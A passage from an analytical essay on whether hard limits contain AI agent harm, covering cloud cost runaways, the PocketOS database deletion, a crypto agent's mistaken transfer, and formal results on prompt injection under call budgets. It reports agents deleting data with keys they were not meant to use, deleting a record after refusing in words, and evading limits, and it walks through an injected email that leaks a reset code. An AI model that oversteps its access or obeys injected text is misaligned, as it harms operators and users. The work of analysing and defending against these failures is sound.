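AWS does have one product that checks the budget first, but it is for quantum computing. *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes the simplest form of reservation, in which the service checks each job before creating it and rejects any that would exceed the remaining budget. For agents, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* also recommends checks before each call instead of alerts afterwards. It proposes separate limits per cycle, per task and per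 day, so that one task cannot use up the whole day's allowance.

### Limits that do not bind

Alerts alone do not stop an agent, so Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services should cut customers off at a set amount unless the customer chooses otherwise. Willison acknowledges that businesses dislike having their applications fail over a budget, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

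That is probably right for a hobby project or an office assistant. It is less clear for an online shop on its busiest day, when an outage may cost more than the overrun. AWS aims its new limit mainly at experiments and learning, and recommends it for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable.

A system can intervene before a run reaches its cap. At about 80% of a run's budget, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and prompts it to answer from what it already has, and it stops the run only at the cap. In 27 trials, the average cost per completed run was $0.014, compared with $0.068 without controls, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The cheaper model may account for much of the saving, so the figures don't show what the hard stop achieved alone.

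A prepaid balance normally acts as a hard limit because the agent stops when the money runs out, but automatic refills remove that limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes how Branden Jenkins, the head of a software company, had set an account to recharge by $1,000 whenever it ran out. Jenkins noticed the cost of a weekend's coding only by checking a dashboard at dinner. In token-bucket terms, the refill rate *r* rises to match the agent's spending, so *b* + *r*·*t* no longer limits it. Kiro's *Set a cap on overage spend, or pre-pay for it* describes the safer arrangement for a coding tool, in which the customer decides each time the balance runs low whether to top it up.

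People can also switch a limit off and forget about it. If a Google Cloud customer lifts a cap to restart a service, the cap stays off for the rest of the month unless the customer raises the amount. An agent that resumes its loop can then spend without that cap until the first of the next month.

### The DN42 scan

Most of the money an agent spent scanning the hobby network DN42 went to AWS resources, which a limit on model calls would not have counted. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the operator gave the agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline. The agent decided to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity, and wrote a template for five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with equipment to spread the load. It then applied the template repeatedly, creating duplicates each time. The operator learned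 of this only when AWS charged their card about a day later.

Like a step limit, a cap on model spending might have prevented some of the duplicates, but not the first set of servers. Even if it had stopped the agent right after the first launch, those servers would have kept running and incurring charges without the agent.

An AWS budget of $100 would have measured the right thing, but too late. The average rate was about $272 an hour, so the agent would have passed $100 in roughly 22 minutes. If the next billing data arrived 12 hours later, the bill would already have been around $3,400. An automatic action that only blocked new launches would then have prevented further duplicates but left the existing servers running.

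The duplicates probably made spending faster as the day went on, which the average doesn't show. If so, stopping the servers halfway through the day would have saved more than half the bill.

If AWS's new spend limit had existed in May, it would have gone further by stopping the servers themselves. How much it saved would have depended on how quickly AWS registered the cost. Google Cloud's caps do not cover the servers it rents out, so they would not have helped with a similar scan run there.

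Controls on server launches would have worked much sooner, because they do not need billing data. If someone had received an alert and shut everything down half an hour after the first launch, the bill would have been about $136 at the average rate, and probably less. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends combining such alerts with a qualitative guard, a rule that blocks expensive types of server. Like a quota on servers, this rule would have blocked the agent's first request.

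### When "reliably" is true

A hard limit does bound a runaway, but at the limit plus the overshoot. For that total to be one the operator can accept, several conditions have to hold:

- **The limit blocks.** Reaching it prevents the next action without waiting for a person to respond.
- **It counts what causes the loss.** If the agent can rent servers or send payments, a count of model calls is not enough.
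- **It covers the whole run.** Helpers, parallel processes and restarts draw on the same allowance, and no two of them can claim the same money.
- **It acts in time.** The program reserves a high enough estimate before each action, or the spending rate multiplied by the delay is a loss the operator can bear.
- **Only a person can raise it.** The balance does not refill by itself, and the agent has no permission to change the limit.
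- **Stopping the agent stops the cost.** Anything it has started either ends with it or has a limit of its own.

An agent that reaches its cap halfway through moving records between databases may leave some in both places and others in neither. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping a small reserve for finishing or undoing the current step, or by having the agent work in steps that either complete fully or change nothing.

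For one agent that only calls a model, a few lines of code in the program around it can meet these conditions and make the limit reliable. An agent that can start, share or buy more things needs counters in more places. Some agents also look for a way around a limit that stops them, so even a loop with no harmful purpose may continue through a tool whose use nobody thought to count.

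## Number of actions and harm per action

A limit that meets these conditions controls how many actions an agent takes, but the loss also depends on how much harm each action does. In some accidents, unlike runaways, a single action does all the damage, and almost any limit loose enough for useful work will allow that action.

### What a limit on actions guarantees

Suppose a hard limit allows an agent at most *Q* actions a day, and no single action can do more harm than *h*ₘₐₓ. If the agent takes *n* actions, which do harm *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on up to *h*ₙ, then:

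*h*₁ + *h*₂ + ... + *h*ₙ ≤ *n*·*h*ₘₐₓ ≤ *Q*·*h*ₘₐₓ

The first step replaces every harm with the largest possible one, and the second holds because *n* cannot exceed *Q*. The derivation doesn't depend on why the agent acts, so the bound covers a loop, a confused agent and an attacker. But it requires measuring each action's harm given the actions before it. If an agent emails a stranger half a password and then the other half, the second email causes nearly all the harm.

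An agent stuck in a loop usually does much less harm than the bound allows, because it repeats roughly the same ordinary action. The total harm is about *Q* times that action's average harm, which is close to the bound only if the worst action is not much worse than the average one.

### An invented support agent

In an invented example, an agent answers customers for an online shop. It is allowed up to 200 emails and 50 refunds a day, with each refund capped at $40. A typical faulty email, such as one with the wrong delivery date, costs the shop $2 in staff time and goodwill. The worst possible email leaks the shop's customer records and costs $500,000.

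| | Emails | Refunds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Daily limit (*Q*) | 200 | 50 |
| Cost of an ordinary faulty action | $2 | up to $40 |
| Cost of a loop that reaches the limit | $400 | up to $2,000 |
| Cost of the worst action (*h*ₘₐₓ) | $500,000 | $40 |
| Guaranteed maximum per day (*Q*·*h*ₘₐₓ) | $100 million | $2,000 |

The shop has capped both the number and the size of refunds, so the most it can lose on refunds is what the worst loop would lose, no matter who chooses them.

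For emails, the guarantee is useless. The $100 million figure is also far too high as a forecast, since the shop can't lose the full value of the same records 200 times. But any quota above zero allows one leak, which costs 1,250 times as much as a full day of looping.

### Average and worst harm under random faults

The shop may still be content with its email quota if leaks are rare enough. Suppose a random fault produces the worst email once in a million emails. If the agent sends all 200, the chance of at least one leak that day is:

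1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%

The expected loss is 200 × 0.000001 × $500,000 = $100 a day, but the shop would actually lose $500,000 to leaks on about two days in 10,000 and nothing on the rest.

Over a year the agent sends 73,000 emails, which gives a 7% chance of a leak and an expected loss of $36,500. If it also gets stuck in an email loop on one day in a hundred, the loops cost an average of $4 a day, or $1,460 a year. Leaks cost 25 times as much on average, but after a year the shop will probably have seen three or four loops and no leak, and may conclude that loops are its main problem.

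The quota does little about this risk. If the agent normally sends 80 emails a day, lowering the limit from 200 to 100 does not change the chance of a leak on a normal day. Lowering it to 40 would halve that chance, but also halve the work the agent gets done. An attacker can try to make the agent send the most damaging email first, rather than wait for a one-in-a-million fault.

The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently in each email. A bad software update might instead attach the customer list to every email the agent sends. The quota would then limit how many strangers received the list, which may matter if most of them delete it unread.

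Nobody has published a reliable rate for such faults. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Most are probably harmless, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The figure therefore measures how often agents could make a permanent mistake, not how often they make one. Anthropic warns that its averages can hide riskier uses and that a single error can have significant consequences.

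### A database deleted in one request

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but Railway, the company hosting the database, also accepted it for deletions. The agent sent one request, and in nine seconds Railway deleted the volume, which held the live data, along with its backups.

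The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane confirmed the recovery (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). This recovery, rather than anything the agent did, made the lasting damage much smaller than it first appeared.

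One of Crane's complaints is that Railway had no rate limit on destructive requests. A rate limit would not have helped, because the agent needed only one such request. A very tight step limit might, by luck, have stopped the agent while it was still looking for a key, but it would also have interrupted a lot of useful work.

A key that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, as would a rule requiring a person to confirm it, which Crane recommends. Railway chose to make the action less harmful. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's deletion request took effect at once. Abdelwahab writes that Railway, after the incident, gave programs' requests the same 48 hours. An agent can still send as many of these requests as before, but each one now does lasting harm only if nobody notices in time to undo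 it.

### A gift of 52 million coins

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency in one transfer. Many reports say that the gift was worth about $250,000 and that the agent meant to send $4. Both figures come from the agent's own post, which the news site ForkLog quotes. The agent's developer, writing as pashpashpash, gives a fuller account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* and says that the agent meant to send about $300.

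The developer had given the agent a social media account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a coin in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million coins. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and sending it to people who begged for money online.

Then the agent's session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The developer started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It relearned its habit of giving from them, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million coins. When someone asked for 4 SOL (a larger cryptocurrency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 of its own coin. It checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed it had just bought all 52 million coins, and sent them all.

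Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* instead reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 coins and sent about a thousand times as many. At the price the article uses, 52,439 coins were worth about $250, so the two versions nearly agree on the value of the intended gift. The developer explains the error in more detail and had access to the agent's records. The plea for money was probably dishonest, but the developer found no hidden instructions or break-in, and the agent had decided to give only a small sum.

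A limit of one gift a day would have allowed this transfer, but a cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked it without affecting the agent's usual gifts. The program enforcing the cap would have needed a price for the coin, which was hard to determine. The developer valued the gift at $450,000. Finance Magnates reports that the recipient could sell it for only about $40,000 because there were so few buyers, but even that is 80 times the cap.

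The cap on value would also have needed a limit on the number of transfers. An agent that still believed it owed someone 52 million coins could have sent them in 900 transfers of $500. With a limit of ten transfers a day, it could have given away at most $5,000 before the developer next checked on it.

### Misjudging the worst action

An operator chooses *Q* but has to find out *h*ₘₐₓ, and both of these operators misjudged it. Crane believed that the access key could only change web domains. Lobstar Wilde's developer had put $50,000 in the wallet and might reasonably have thought the agent could lose no more than that. Strangers then raised the amount it could lose to about ten times as much, without consulting the developer.

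An account balance caps the value an agent can transfer, as long as the balance stays low. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents know when not to act, an agent tried to transfer $5 million just because that was in the instruction. The transfer failed only because the account did not hold enough money. In another test, the instruction was to archive a single file and then delete everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash did both without asking for confirmation, destroying the archive it had just made.

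### How common these accidents are

Deletions turn up more often than runaway bills in public reports. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a company that sells data security. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), they sorted 137 cases in which AI systems did real damage:

| Type of damage | Cases | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 | 47% |
| Disruption of services or physical systems | 30 | 22% |
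| Silent corruption, such as invented records | 23 | 17% |
| Financial harm, including runaway bills | 19 | 14% |

These categories do not correspond exactly to single actions and runaways. An agent can delete files one at a time, and some of the service disruptions came from loops. The financial cases include a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days, presumably through a series of different bad trades. The collection also contains errors. Three of its cases involve loops with the same $47,000 bill, which suggests that one story may appear more than once. Its summary of the PocketOS case lists some data as permanently lost, although both companies had reported the recovery a month earlier. People are also more likely to publicize a lost database than a modest bill. Still, this bias would have to be very large for runaways to be the typical accident.

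*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, gives clearer examples of one command doing all the harm. In one report, misplaced quotation marks made a command wipe an entire drive. In another, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which "~" also stands for.

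In the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Some of these reports describe attacks that researchers demonstrated, so the share for accidents alone may differ. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

More recent models have caused similar accidents. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database, and that backups saved only part of the data. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series.

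The same agent can fail in both ways. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) grouped 437 cases in which harmless instructions led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do damage. In some groups, the agent wiped whole folders to start clean. In another, it set up endless loops or background programs that kept using the computer's resources. An operator who prepares only for loops is therefore unprepared for some of this agent's accidents.

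In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-4o, four tasks with at most ten turns each. The limit stopped one kind of failure but not the other. In one run, an agent asked to calculate an average profit found the right answer early, then repeated the same calculation until the limit stopped it. In another, a user told an agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent refused in words, then read the database several times and wrote code to remove the record, all within its ten turns. This was misuse rather than an accident, because the user asked for the deletion, but an agent that deleted the record by mistake would have stayed within the limit just as easily.

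### Counting in smaller units

Whether an accident counts as one action or many depends partly on which part of the system does the counting. If a command wipes a drive, the program around the model counts one tool call, while the file system may count a hundred thousand deletions. A file-system limit of 100 deletions an hour would stop the command after the first 100 files. A cap on the value of a transfer works similarly, because it counts dollars instead of transfers.

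There is not always a smaller unit to limit. Railway received a single request to delete a volume and had no reason to count the files on it. If one password opens everything, an email that leaks it is as harmful as an email that leaks a thousand passwords.

An operator can also give each type of action its own weight. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, a post on the software engineering blog tianpan.co, points out that a request to delete a customer record may use only 100 tokens, while 50,000 tokens of reasoning may change nothing outside the model. It proposes a second budget that weights actions by how far their effects reach and whether anyone can undo them. If the program enforcing this budget deducts at least the most harm each action could do, and refuses any action that would exceed the budget, total harm cannot exceed the budget.

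The prices are hard to set. In the invented shop, any email might leak the customer records, so the program would have to charge $500,000 for each. The price can fall only if another safeguard lowers the worst case, such as an email tool without access to other customers' records. If the worst email then cost $500, the guaranteed maximum for 200 emails would fall from $100 million to $100,000.

Zhong and colleagues reduce the worst-case damage to files by holding an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This works for deleted or overwritten files, but nobody can reverse a leak once a stranger has read the data.

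### A narrower first premise

The first premise, that the harm from a malfunction grows with the number of actions, is therefore too broad. It holds when an accidental runaway repeats ordinary actions that each add a similar amount of harm. Growing transcripts make the cost rise faster than the number of actions. A loop that keeps deleting the same database does all its harm on the first pass, so stopping it early prevents almost no harm.

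For malfunctions in general, a hard limit guarantees only that the total harm stays below *Q*·*h*ₘₐₓ. That is enough for the shop's refunds, where the worst action costs $40, but for its emails the shop is relying on the most harmful ones being rare.

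## Choosing the worst permitted actions

The email quota is acceptable for the invented online shop as long as the most harmful email is a one-in-a-million accident. An adversary can make the agent send that email on purpose. Adversarial optimization means choosing the permitted actions that do the most harm or best serve a harmful goal. The third premise, that an adversary can do serious harm within the permitted number of actions, depends on how much damage this choice adds.

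### From average harm to maximum harm

If a malfunctioning agent takes *Q* actions without regard to their harm, the expected total is *Q* times the average harm. An adversary who knows what each action would do can start with the worst one. For any quota of at least one action:

random malfunction: expected harm = *Q*·*h*ₘₑₐₙ

well-informed adversary: harm ≥ *h*ₘₐₓ

The adversary's line no longer contains the quota *Q*. The table shows the effect for the shop, where a faulty email costs $2 and the worst email costs $500,000.

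| Emails allowed per day | Loop that reaches the limit | One email chosen to leak the records | Leak compared with loop |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | $400 | $500,000 | 1,250 times |
| 20 | $40 | $500,000 | 12,500 times |
| 1 | $2 | $500,000 | 250,000 times |

Lowering the limit from 200 emails to 20 cuts the number an agent stuck in a loop can send by 90%, but it does not prevent the leak. It would also block three quarters of the 80 emails the agent sends on a normal day.

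*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, compares random choice to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple taken is very likely to be good. But someone who searches for the rotten apple will get it, even if they may take only one apple.

The difference also affects where an operator should spend money on protection. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among sites that face either chance events or an intelligent opponent. Against chance, the money should be concentrated on the sites where it prevents the most expected damage. An intelligent opponent will strike the most vulnerable sites, so the money should instead be spread to reduce the damage possible there.

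Suppose the shop's agent can also email out a confidential supplier contract, which would cost the shop $300,000. If the shop protects only the customer records, the worst case falls only from $500,000 to $300,000, because an attacker will take the contract instead. A random fault would not switch targets in response to the protection.

### A budget of one message

A secret can leak even when a limit works as intended. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves this for a simple kind of agent that plans from the user's request before it reads anything an outsider could have written. A trusted program carries out the plan, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call. The language model reads emails while the plan is carried out, and if it obeys an instruction in one, it makes a call that is not in the plan.

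One of the monitors enforces a budget. It keeps a count of the remaining calls for each limited tool, subtracts one for every call it allows, and denies further calls when the count reaches zero. It applies the same rule whether a call comes from the plan or from an injected instruction.

In the example that Dongol calls Budget Race, a user named Alice has an agent that can send one message per run. Its plan is to read her calendar, a private reset code and an incoming email, and to reply with the calendar if the email asks for a meeting. The attacker's email asks for a meeting and adds an instruction to include the reset code. The attack then runs as follows:

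1. The agent reads the calendar and the code. It may still send one message.
2. It reads the attacker's email.
3. The model obeys the email before the plan reaches its own reply, and sends the code. The monitor allows this and lowers the count to zero.
4. The plan tries to send the calendar, and the monitor denies it.

Dongol proves that at most one message ever goes out. But the limit bounds "how many calls happen, not which ones", so the attacker still gets the code. The limit also blocks Alice's legitimate reply. With a budget of two, both the reply and the code would have gone out.

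In Budget First, the plan sends the calendar before reading the email and showing it to Alice. The budget is still one message, and sending the calendar uses it up. When the attacker's text arrives, the monitor therefore denies every injected message, whatever it contains.

The protection therefore depends on how much of the budget is left when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the budget were five messages and the plan used one beforehand, the attacker would have four and would need only one. Dongol accordingly recommends using up budgets before untrusted content arrives. A budget of zero stops the attack because it forbids sending altogether, as a qualitative guard would. The agent then can't answer the email it has just read, so this arrangement suits a daily report better than a customer-service inbox.

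Human approval can have the same weakness as the budget. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but her approval permits the next message, whatever it says. An injected instruction can make the model send private data before the reply, using up the approval. If her approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the model can send nothing else, although the timing of the message may still reveal some information.

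### How the proofs work

To prove that an attack adds a leak, Dongol needs a definition that separates leaks from intended disclosure. Alice wants her agent to send her calendar to people who request a meeting, so if anything outsiders learned counted as a leak, her agent would be leaking even when it worked as intended.

The definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same text, Alice's secrets differ, and the attacker observes different messages. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, for every such leak, the reference agent could also reveal the difference between those secrets, perhaps in reply to a different email.

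Budget Race fails this test. Suppose two runs have the same calendar and malicious email, but their reset codes are 1234 and 5678. The real agent sends 1234 in one run and 5678 in the other. The reference agent sends the calendar or nothing, and behaves the same way in both runs. The proof extends this to every possible email by showing that two reference runs that receive the same emails and differ only in the code always stay at the same step of the plan and send the same messages. The injection is therefore responsible for the leak.

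Proving that Budget First is safe is harder, because one successful attack would refute it. The proof again compares two runs with different secrets and the same email, this time using the real agent. It shows that whenever the model obeys an instruction to send something in one run, it does so at the same point in the other. The monitor denies both calls because the count is already zero, so the attacker sees no difference between them. Any difference the attacker does see comes from the planned calendar message, which the reference agent also sends.

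This result holds for any way the model might read text as an instruction to send a message, and for any schedule on which it obeys, provided the schedule doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified both results.

The guarantee is also narrower in other ways. It covers only leaks, not other harm such as deleted files, and each injected instruction can make only one call. It also covers only the sending tool. If the attacker can see the agent's requests to the inbox, the model could hide a secret in one of them, and that leak would not count against the sending budget.

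Many agents have no fixed plan, because the model chooses each step as it goes. Dongol leaves them out because they offer no reference agent for comparison. Operators of such agents can't rely on Budget First, because nothing ensures that the legitimate message goes out before the agent reads untrusted text. Budget Race is still a realistic danger, since an injected instruction can use up any allowance the agent has left.

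The definition also ignores how much an attacker learns. Suppose a plan lets outsiders guess a secret number and tells them whether each guess is right. Under the definition, an injection that reveals the whole number causes no new leak, because for any two possible numbers, some guess would already have told them apart. In practice, a yes-or-no answer to one guess usually reveals far less than the number itself. A limit on guesses can therefore protect the secret, but the definition doesn't account for that protection.

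### Random and targeted failures in networks

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared random failures with deliberate attacks by removing the same number of nodes from a network either at random or in order of importance. They measured damage by the network's diameter, which they defined as the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. A larger diameter makes it harder for nodes to communicate.

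Their main model was a scale-free network of 10,000 nodes, in which most nodes have only a few links and a few hubs have very many. Removing 5% of the nodes at random left the diameter unchanged, because nearly all of those removed had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the diameter.

They found a larger contrast on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing up to 2.5% of the nodes, or about 155, had no effect on the diameter, but removing the 155 most connected nodes more than tripled it. When around 3% were removed in this targeted way, the network broke into isolated pieces. Only about 0.33% of internet routers were out of order at any time, so the network had a wide margin against ordinary faults.

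A quota of 155 removals would have been ample protection against accidents but almost none against an informed attacker. The experiment closely parallels an email quota because the accident and the attack involve the same number of actions and differ only in which actions are chosen. It doesn't show how large the gap between accidental and deliberate harm is for AI agents, which depends on each agent's tools and data.

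### Staying below a threshold

Many limits cap the size of each action instead of the number of actions, and an adversary can plan around those too. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) examines alarms in a room-sized water treatment plant. An alarm goes off when a sensor reading differs too much from what a model of the plant predicts.

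In one stage, a pump adds acid whenever the water's pH rises above 7.05. The researchers faked a high reading so that the pump kept running. The alarm caught their early attacks easily. They then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who chooses false readings that stay just below it. If the operators lower the threshold, this attacker adjusts the false readings to stay below the new one. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so the researchers measured how much damage the attacker could do before anyone noticed.

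The attacker aimed to push the pH below 5, where the acid damages membranes and pipes. This took more than five minutes with the best model of the plant and less than three with two weaker models. A tighter check therefore delayed the attack but could not prevent it.

A check that keeps a running total of small deviations did better in another stage, where the attacker tried to overflow a tank by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. A test that judged each reading separately could prevent the overflow only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. The running-total check prevented it at a setting that produced a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

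Banks face a similar problem with cash. In the United States, they must report any cash deposit over $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report split large sums into smaller deposits, which is known as structuring. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for American bank examiners, lists structuring among the suspected crimes that banks report most often. In a case described by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, a man handed a teller two stacks of $10,000 to deposit in two accounts. When the teller began to fill in a report, he took $100 off each stack. He eventually deposited only $9,900 and was later convicted.

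Someone who deposits $9,900 in cash at a time can bank $100,000 in 11 visits. According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), banks do not add up deposits from different business days toward the $10,000 threshold for a currency transaction report, so they must look for the pattern and report it separately as suspicious. This requires judgment because, as FFIEC points out, deposits of $9,900 on Monday and Wednesday may be innocent.

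A lower reporting threshold makes it more work to split a large sum into transactions that go unreported. Some money-services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, as Blankenship (2026) explains in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. Moving $100,000 at $990 a time takes 102 transactions. But a lower threshold also produces more reports about ordinary customers, and the Treasury is considering higher thresholds for banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

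In addition to the reporting threshold, American law makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. This rule is qualitative because it depends on why someone made the deposits.

The alarms and bank reports only notify someone, so they are weaker than a hard limit. But an adversary can respond to a hard limit on size in the same way, as with the thousand refunds of $49 that a $50 approval rule would let through. If an operator limits only the size of each action or only the number of actions, an adversary will increase the other. The shop's refund limits prevent this by capping both.

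### An attacker who does not know the worst action

An attacker may not know what an agent has access to, let alone which action would harm its operator the most, and this uncertainty makes attacks less effective. Urbina and colleagues also simulated attacks on a power grid through the equipment that controls its frequency. Such an attacker can't predict exactly how much electricity consumers will use, and a wrong guess may set off the alarm. The researchers therefore expect real attackers to be more cautious, and do less damage, than the all-knowing one in their simulation.

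*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models choices that range from random to perfect. The model multiplies each option's ordinary probability by *e*ᵏᵛ, where *v* is the option's value to the chooser and *k* is the chooser's optimizing power, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *k* = 0, the probabilities don't change. As *k* grows, they concentrate on the most valuable option.

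In the shop's case, suppose the leak is worth 1 to the attacker and every other email is worth 0. The leak ordinarily has a probability of one in a million.

| Optimizing power *k* | Chance that a given email leaks the records | At least one leak in 20 emails | At least one leak in 200 emails |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 35% | 99% |
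| 20 | 99.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At *k* = 5, lowering the quota from 200 to 20 makes a leak about ten times less likely, as it does for random faults. At *k* = 20, the first email almost certainly leaks the records, so the quota is irrelevant. The table illustrates this pattern and shows that a quota can help against an adversary who chooses badly, but it doesn't predict actual risk, because nobody has measured *k* for real attackers.

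However, an attacker who hijacks an agent can often have the agent choose for them. In Budget Race, the attacker doesn't know the reset code. The email asks for it, and the model fills it in from the agent's memory. An attacker could similarly ask the shop's agent to find and send the most sensitive file it can open. The search uses steps but no emails, so the email quota doesn't restrict it. An agent that pursues a harmful goal of its own may not need to search, because it can already see which tools and data it has.

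The attacker also doesn't need the worst action. If the shop's agent sent out 1% of the customer records, and the harm were proportional, the loss would be $5,000, still more than 12 times the cost of a full day's loop. Each company's quota limits only its own agent, so an attacker can send the same email to thousands of companies and profit from the few whose agents have something valuable to reveal.

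### An agent that is allowed to do very little

Another objection is that an adversary has nothing worth choosing if an agent has only a few harmless actions available. This is correct when all the permitted actions do about the same harm. Albert and colleagues also tested a network in which every node had roughly the same number of links. Random failures steadily damaged this network by increasing its diameter, but removing the most connected nodes did not do substantially more damage, so an attacker gained little by choosing which nodes to remove. An adversary likewise gains little by choosing among the shop's capped refunds.

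An adversary can do as much harm as the worst permitted action allows, so a short list of permitted actions helps only if it leaves out the dangerous ones. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only a single type of request. An agent that can choose among a thousand product descriptions to display may have no dangerous option.

The number of possible action sequences also grows quickly. An agent that chooses among five permitted actions at each of ten steps can follow 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, sequences. Most may be harmless, but an operator who has only checked each action separately could miss a harmful sequence.

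Dongol gives an example in which even one permitted web address can reveal a secret. The monitor lets the agent fetch only a newsletter's page, and the attacker can see whether the agent fetches it. An injected instruction tells the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0, and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor blocks the forbidden page, but the attacker still learns whether the secret is 0, because the newsletter request arrives only if it is.

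This reveals only one yes-or-no answer per run. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who could repeat this with a different question in each run would need at most 20 runs to learn it. If the operator allowed one run a day, that would take up to 20 days. A reset code would probably have expired by then, but a customer's home address would still be useful to the attacker.

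## Manipulated agents that stay within their limits

Shopping agents are a good test of the third premise, that an adversary can do serious harm within the permitted number of actions, because they read text that sellers write and then spend a customer's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such purchases, relies on limits to contain an agent that a seller has tricked. Three groups of researchers attacked it in 2026. Correctly set limits capped what a tricked agent could spend, but the agent could still buy the wrong product, help set the limit too high, or give away data without spending anything.

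### How AP2 gives an agent permission to pay

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives examples of possible user requests, such as buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 or two concert tickets for at most $1,000.

The agent needs two mandates, which are digitally signed permissions whose signatures become invalid if the text is altered. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the payment mandate covers how much it pays and to whom. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to approve them. A user who is present sees the finished cart and approves that exact purchase. A user who will be away approves an "open" mandate with conditions, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a purchase that meets those conditions.

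AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions for payments. An amount range limits the size of each payment, a recurrence condition limits how often the agent can pay, and a budget limits the total. Besides these quantitative guards, the mandate can include a qualitative one, a list of allowed payees. In Google's worked example, the agent may pay up to $200 to one named shop within an hour, and it pays $199.

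The shopping agent drafts the mandate from its conversation with the user, so it writes all of these conditions, including the amount range and the list of payees. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary program code, shows the draft to the user, who approves or rejects it. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the purchase against the conditions before it lets the agent pay. This check must also run in ordinary code, so text that manipulates a language model has no effect on it.

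### The claim that harm is "strictly bounded"

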